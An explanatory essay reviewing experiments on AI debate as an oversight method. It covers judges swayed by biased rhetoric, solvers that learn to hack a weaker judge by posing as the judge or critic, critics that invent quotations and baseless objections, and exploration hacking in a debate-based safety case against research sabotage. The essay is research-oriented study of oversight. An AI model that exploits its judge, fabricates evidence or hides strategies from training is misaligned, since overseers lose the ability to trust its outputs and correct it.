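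Consultancy may have scored low partly because the researchers told consultants, but not debaters, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Comparing debate with the judge alone avoids this problem, and the difference is small. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with about 81% without debate. Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as small and demonstrative.

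The measure is useful for choosing how to reward an AI, since it shows whether the AI does better by being honest. But a judge who ignored every argument would also score high if it already believed the right answers. The score has to be compared with what the judge would have believed without the arguments, and even then it doesn't show whether the judge checked anything.

### Premises that nothing settles

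The judges in these experiments could often settle a dispute by finding the right quotation or test case. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need evidence of this kind. They argue that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Quotations were not always enough, even for short stories. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. For example, a judge deciding whether a character lied out of pride or fear can verify every word the character says but still has to rely on someone's interpretation.

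Checks can also be wrong. An automated review by Elasky and colleagues flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. A critic could truthfully say that a good program would fail this test, and a judge could confirm this by running it, but the judge would be wrong to conclude that the program was bad.

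In mathematics, a correct final answer can hide an unchecked step. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments after seeing this problem in pilot debates. One proposer found the right number by assuming that the best sequence of values falls at a constant rate. The critic accepted this assumption without proof and then checked the arithmetic. A judge who relied on that check would have been right without good grounds for the step the answer depended on. In another debate, the critic approved a wrong answer after what it called an exhaustive check.

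Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can eventually help with research proposals and experimental designs by breaking a vague judgment into smaller objections, but they haven't tested this. Only some of those objections would be easy to check. Suppose a critic objects that a proposed drug trial compares volunteers with people who declined to take part, and that volunteers tend to be healthier. The judge can read the proposal to see whom it compares. But the objection also depends on whether the difference in health is large enough to spoil the result, and for that the judge may have only the critic's estimate and the proposer's reply.

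## Experiments that reward or alter persuasion

A judge who has only the critic's estimate and the proposer's reply may side with whichever sounds better. Researchers can test for this by changing how one debater argues while keeping the evidence the same. If the verdicts change, the evidence can't be the cause. Training the debaters is a harder test of the judge, because it rewards them thousands of times for whatever wins.

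### The same evidence with different rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The judges saw only the debaters' accounts. Each judge read one debate, chose a suspect and earned a small bonus if the choice was correct.

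In most of the debates, one side's arguments had been altered to exploit a known bias. The four biases were anchoring (relying too much on what one hears first), fallacy oversight (missing errors in reasoning), pro-jargon bias (trusting technical language) and verbosity bias (preferring longer arguments). Half of the altered debates favoured the side accusing the culprit and half favoured the other.

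On average, the changes shifted verdicts toward the side with the altered arguments by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval, 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker had the altered arguments and 50% of the time when the second speaker had them. The reported shift is about half of this 17-point difference.

The 17 points also give a rough minimum for how many verdicts depended on rhetoric. At least one judge in six would have picked whichever side had the altered arguments. Those judges would have reached the opposite verdict on the same evidence, so the evidence can't have decided their verdicts. The experiment doesn't show whether the other judges had good grounds for theirs.

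No single type of change had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, each based on a fraction of the judges. The longer arguments also differed from the originals in more than wording, so some judges may have responded to their content.

Liu and colleagues had also tested every altered debate on six model judges. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one judge toward the altered side and none away from it, and regenerated the rest until they passed. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points are a poor measure of how much ordinary rhetoric matters. They may better reflect the effects of training, which also discards whatever fails to move a judge.

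The 33 judges who later named the right type of bias had chosen the altered side 46% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 88 who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, and this difference was significant. But they identified it after giving their verdicts, and people who have just voted against a side may be more likely to call it biased.

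Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was the same in every version of a given story, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. The two figures average about 52%, barely better than guessing, which suggests the debates gave most judges little basis for a decision. Rhetoric probably has more influence in such cases than in debates where a quotation or a test case can settle the question.

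Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These explanations reveal more about a judge's grounds than the verdict alone does. It is still unclear whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since such evidence may only have happened to point to the culprit in these four stories.

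### Training debaters to win

Liu and colleagues told their models which biases to exploit. A model in training may learn the same tactics without being told, if they help it win debates.

An early attempt to train language models to debate, by Ansh Radhakrishnan in 2023, didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. The results were more encouraging in a 2024 paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which a small Llama model learned to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants increased how often they convinced the judge from 36% to about 50%, but didn't make the judge more accurate.

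Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. A different model, GPT-4o, then judged the speeches. The debaters who had done best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge they had trained with.

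The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, and little from refutation. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading a single consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% after a debate. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, were as useful as debates with two.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

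In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text and used harder questions, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to act as both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

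One comparison run trained a solver without a critic, and another trained a solver with rewards based on the true answers. The runs with a judge used the true answers only for measurement.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

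Suppose a judge sees 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The solver then learns to write more convincingly without getting better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 69% to 93%, but the judge's MCC has fallen from about 0.69 to 0.33. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance, in favour of the solution being correct, has fallen from 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 to about 0.99/0.80, or 1.2, so an acceptance is now very weak evidence that a solution is correct.

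Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic.

| Reward for the solver | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Held | Held steady for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. That is only about two percentage points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Accuracy also didn't fall afterwards, which is the more useful result because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on questions with no known answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

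Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the absent critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also declared problems flawed and wrote with more authority than its work justified. The judge model was the same as before, but the solver had learned to write solutions that the judge would accept. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept claims that the solver hadn't justified.

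With a critic, the solver didn't develop most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge worked through the solution and the objections step by step. This suggests that its verdicts were better justified as well as more accurate, although the evidence comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. No opponent had an incentive to point out the bad step, even though small steps should be easier to judge. Runs in which the critic didn't train alongside the solver did no better than runs without a critic.

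The team also noticed that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a solver could learn to exploit the judge from fairly few questions and then use the same tactics on the rest.

### What the critics learned

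The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way when it was instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections were good and identified steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

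In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of the critic's objections, the objections kept getting longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, and all three gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, judge hacking is probably the normal outcome of debate training.

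In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the critic may block substantive objections and let subtle flaws through. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They also say they can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They therefore want the critic to attack that answer as hard as possible, like a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt.

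That approach is reasonable for developers, who need the verdicts to reward better solutions on the whole, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a single verdict. A judge who knows the critic will object to everything can't treat an objection as a sign of error and has to check whether the objection is sound.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge that could check very little, by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic now routinely bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The extra round made no difference to the stronger judge, which was already reliable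 after hearing the critic.

The replies were not especially well argued. Solvers used capital letters and accused the critic of various failings. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had both the criticism and the reply. Perhaps even a denial in capital letters gave the judge a reason to look at the disputed step.

Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the models to misbehave. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. A critic told to mislead a weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them as real. The judge became less reliable, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training can therefore produce a better solver even when many of the judge's individual verdicts are poorly justified.

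Another experiment tested whether a critic could learn to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers rewarded the critic when the judge correctly accepted or rejected the solution, but it learned slowly. A critic rewarded just for saying whether a solution was correct learned to do this well. So the difficulty was in convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Either way, knowing the truth helped less in persuading this judge than debate's supporters would hope.

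### When accuracy and reliability come apart

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When each had two turns, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

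Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. This may explain part of the difference. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most 5% of the time, so it has a strong incentive to invent others. In both experiments, though, the solver improved when it had a critic, and the critic could gain reward by misleading the judge unless something prevented it. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both experiments, describe preventing this exploitation as an open challenge.

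A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, possibly because the solver needs only a difference in reward between its better and worse attempts. Suppose the critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns twice as much reward on average as a wrong one. But a reader learns almost nothing from a single rejection, because its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the critic wins every time, even the difference in reward disappears, as may have happened in the runs without word limits.

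Without a critic, the judge's approval can rise with little or no improvement in the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics problems with several judges, in twelve pairings. The judges accepted more answers after training in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 points. One judge accepted a solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

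Wang also trained the models on the true answers to check whether they could have improved at all. The larger model gained about 5 points, so the judges were probably the reason it hadn't improved when trained with them. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the true answers, so its results are weak evidence about judge hacking. Wang also found that judges who were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less often by the end. None of these judges reasoned before answering, so a more careful judge might have done better.

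### Correct answers and good reasons

These mathematics experiments all measure success by the final answer. A solver can get the right answer for a bad reason, and the reward will then reinforce both.

Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in its simplest form. The solver crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A critic would be right to object to this method. But Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule on the final answer alone, so it should accept the solution anyway.

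To do so with good grounds, the judge has to divide 64 by 16 itself. Kenton and colleagues recognise this as a weakness of their design, because a judge who finds a flaw in the solution can no longer rely on it and must solve the problem independently. That is usually much harder than spotting the flaw, and debate was supposed to spare the judge that work. A less careful judge might accept cancelling the sixes as valid arithmetic and reach the same verdict, and the accuracy figures would count both judges as correct.

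The rise from 72.6% to 74.7% is therefore evidence that critics helped the solver reach correct answers, but not that its reasoning improved by the same amount. Training on true answers has the same problem. A developer who cared about the reasoning could tell the judge to reject solutions with invalid steps, but would then need a way to check whether the judge was right about those steps.

### What a safety case would need

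Developers would like to infer from these experiments that they can trust a system trained by debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what that inference would require in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case is for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

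The argument depends on four claims. Training must have brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them. When debaters play those strategies, the system must give wrong answers no more than some small fraction of the time. That fraction must not grow once the system is in use, which Buhl and colleagues hope to ensure by continuing to train it. And the setting must tolerate the errors that remain. If an agent takes 500 actions with an error rate of 1%, it will make about five bad ones, so the developer would have to show that serious sabotage takes considerably more than five bad actions.

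Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence about the first claim. They matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%. This is consistent with both having settled on stable strategies, but those strategies might not be the best available. Buhl and colleagues worry especially about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. If a critic knew a decisive objection but never raised it, its reward would level off just as if it had run out of good objections.

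None of these experiments rules out exploration hacking. The experiment that comes closest to testing for it is the one in which solvers were told to give wrong answers and learned to ignore the instruction, and Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. A model that follows a prompt until training rewards something else isn't trying to protect its behaviour from training. Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to detect exploration hacking, such as training the critic further against a fixed solver to see whether the solver's reward drops, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

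The experiments bear most directly on the second claim, which requires a debate game in which correct answers win and a judge whose systematic errors are small enough. Without word limits, the most successful strategy that Kenton and colleagues' critics found was to exploit the judge, so that game failed the requirement with that judge. With the limits, the game did much better. The sketch itself uses a different game, prover-estimator debate, which is designed to prevent debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* reports the first full trial of that game with reinforcement learning, but results from one set of rules may not hold for another.

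The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates human judgment, so developers would have to show both that people are reliable enough and that the model imitates them accurately. UK AISI suggests testing people in trial debates with known answers. The detective-story experiment was effectively such a trial, and it found a systematic error. It doesn't show that the error would be as large in the debates the sketch describes, where people judge one narrow claim at the end of an argument about AI research. UK AISI doubts that good results on questions with checkable answers would hold for other questions, and doesn't know how small the judges' errors would have to be.

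The experiments don't test the claims about continued training and tolerance of errors. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, and they present the sketch mainly as a guide to the missing research.

Even a complete version of UK AISI's sketch would support trust in the system's answers rather than in its reasons, because UK AISI defines honesty there as giving correct answers. A research agent that simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes would be honest by that definition, even though that method is invalid.
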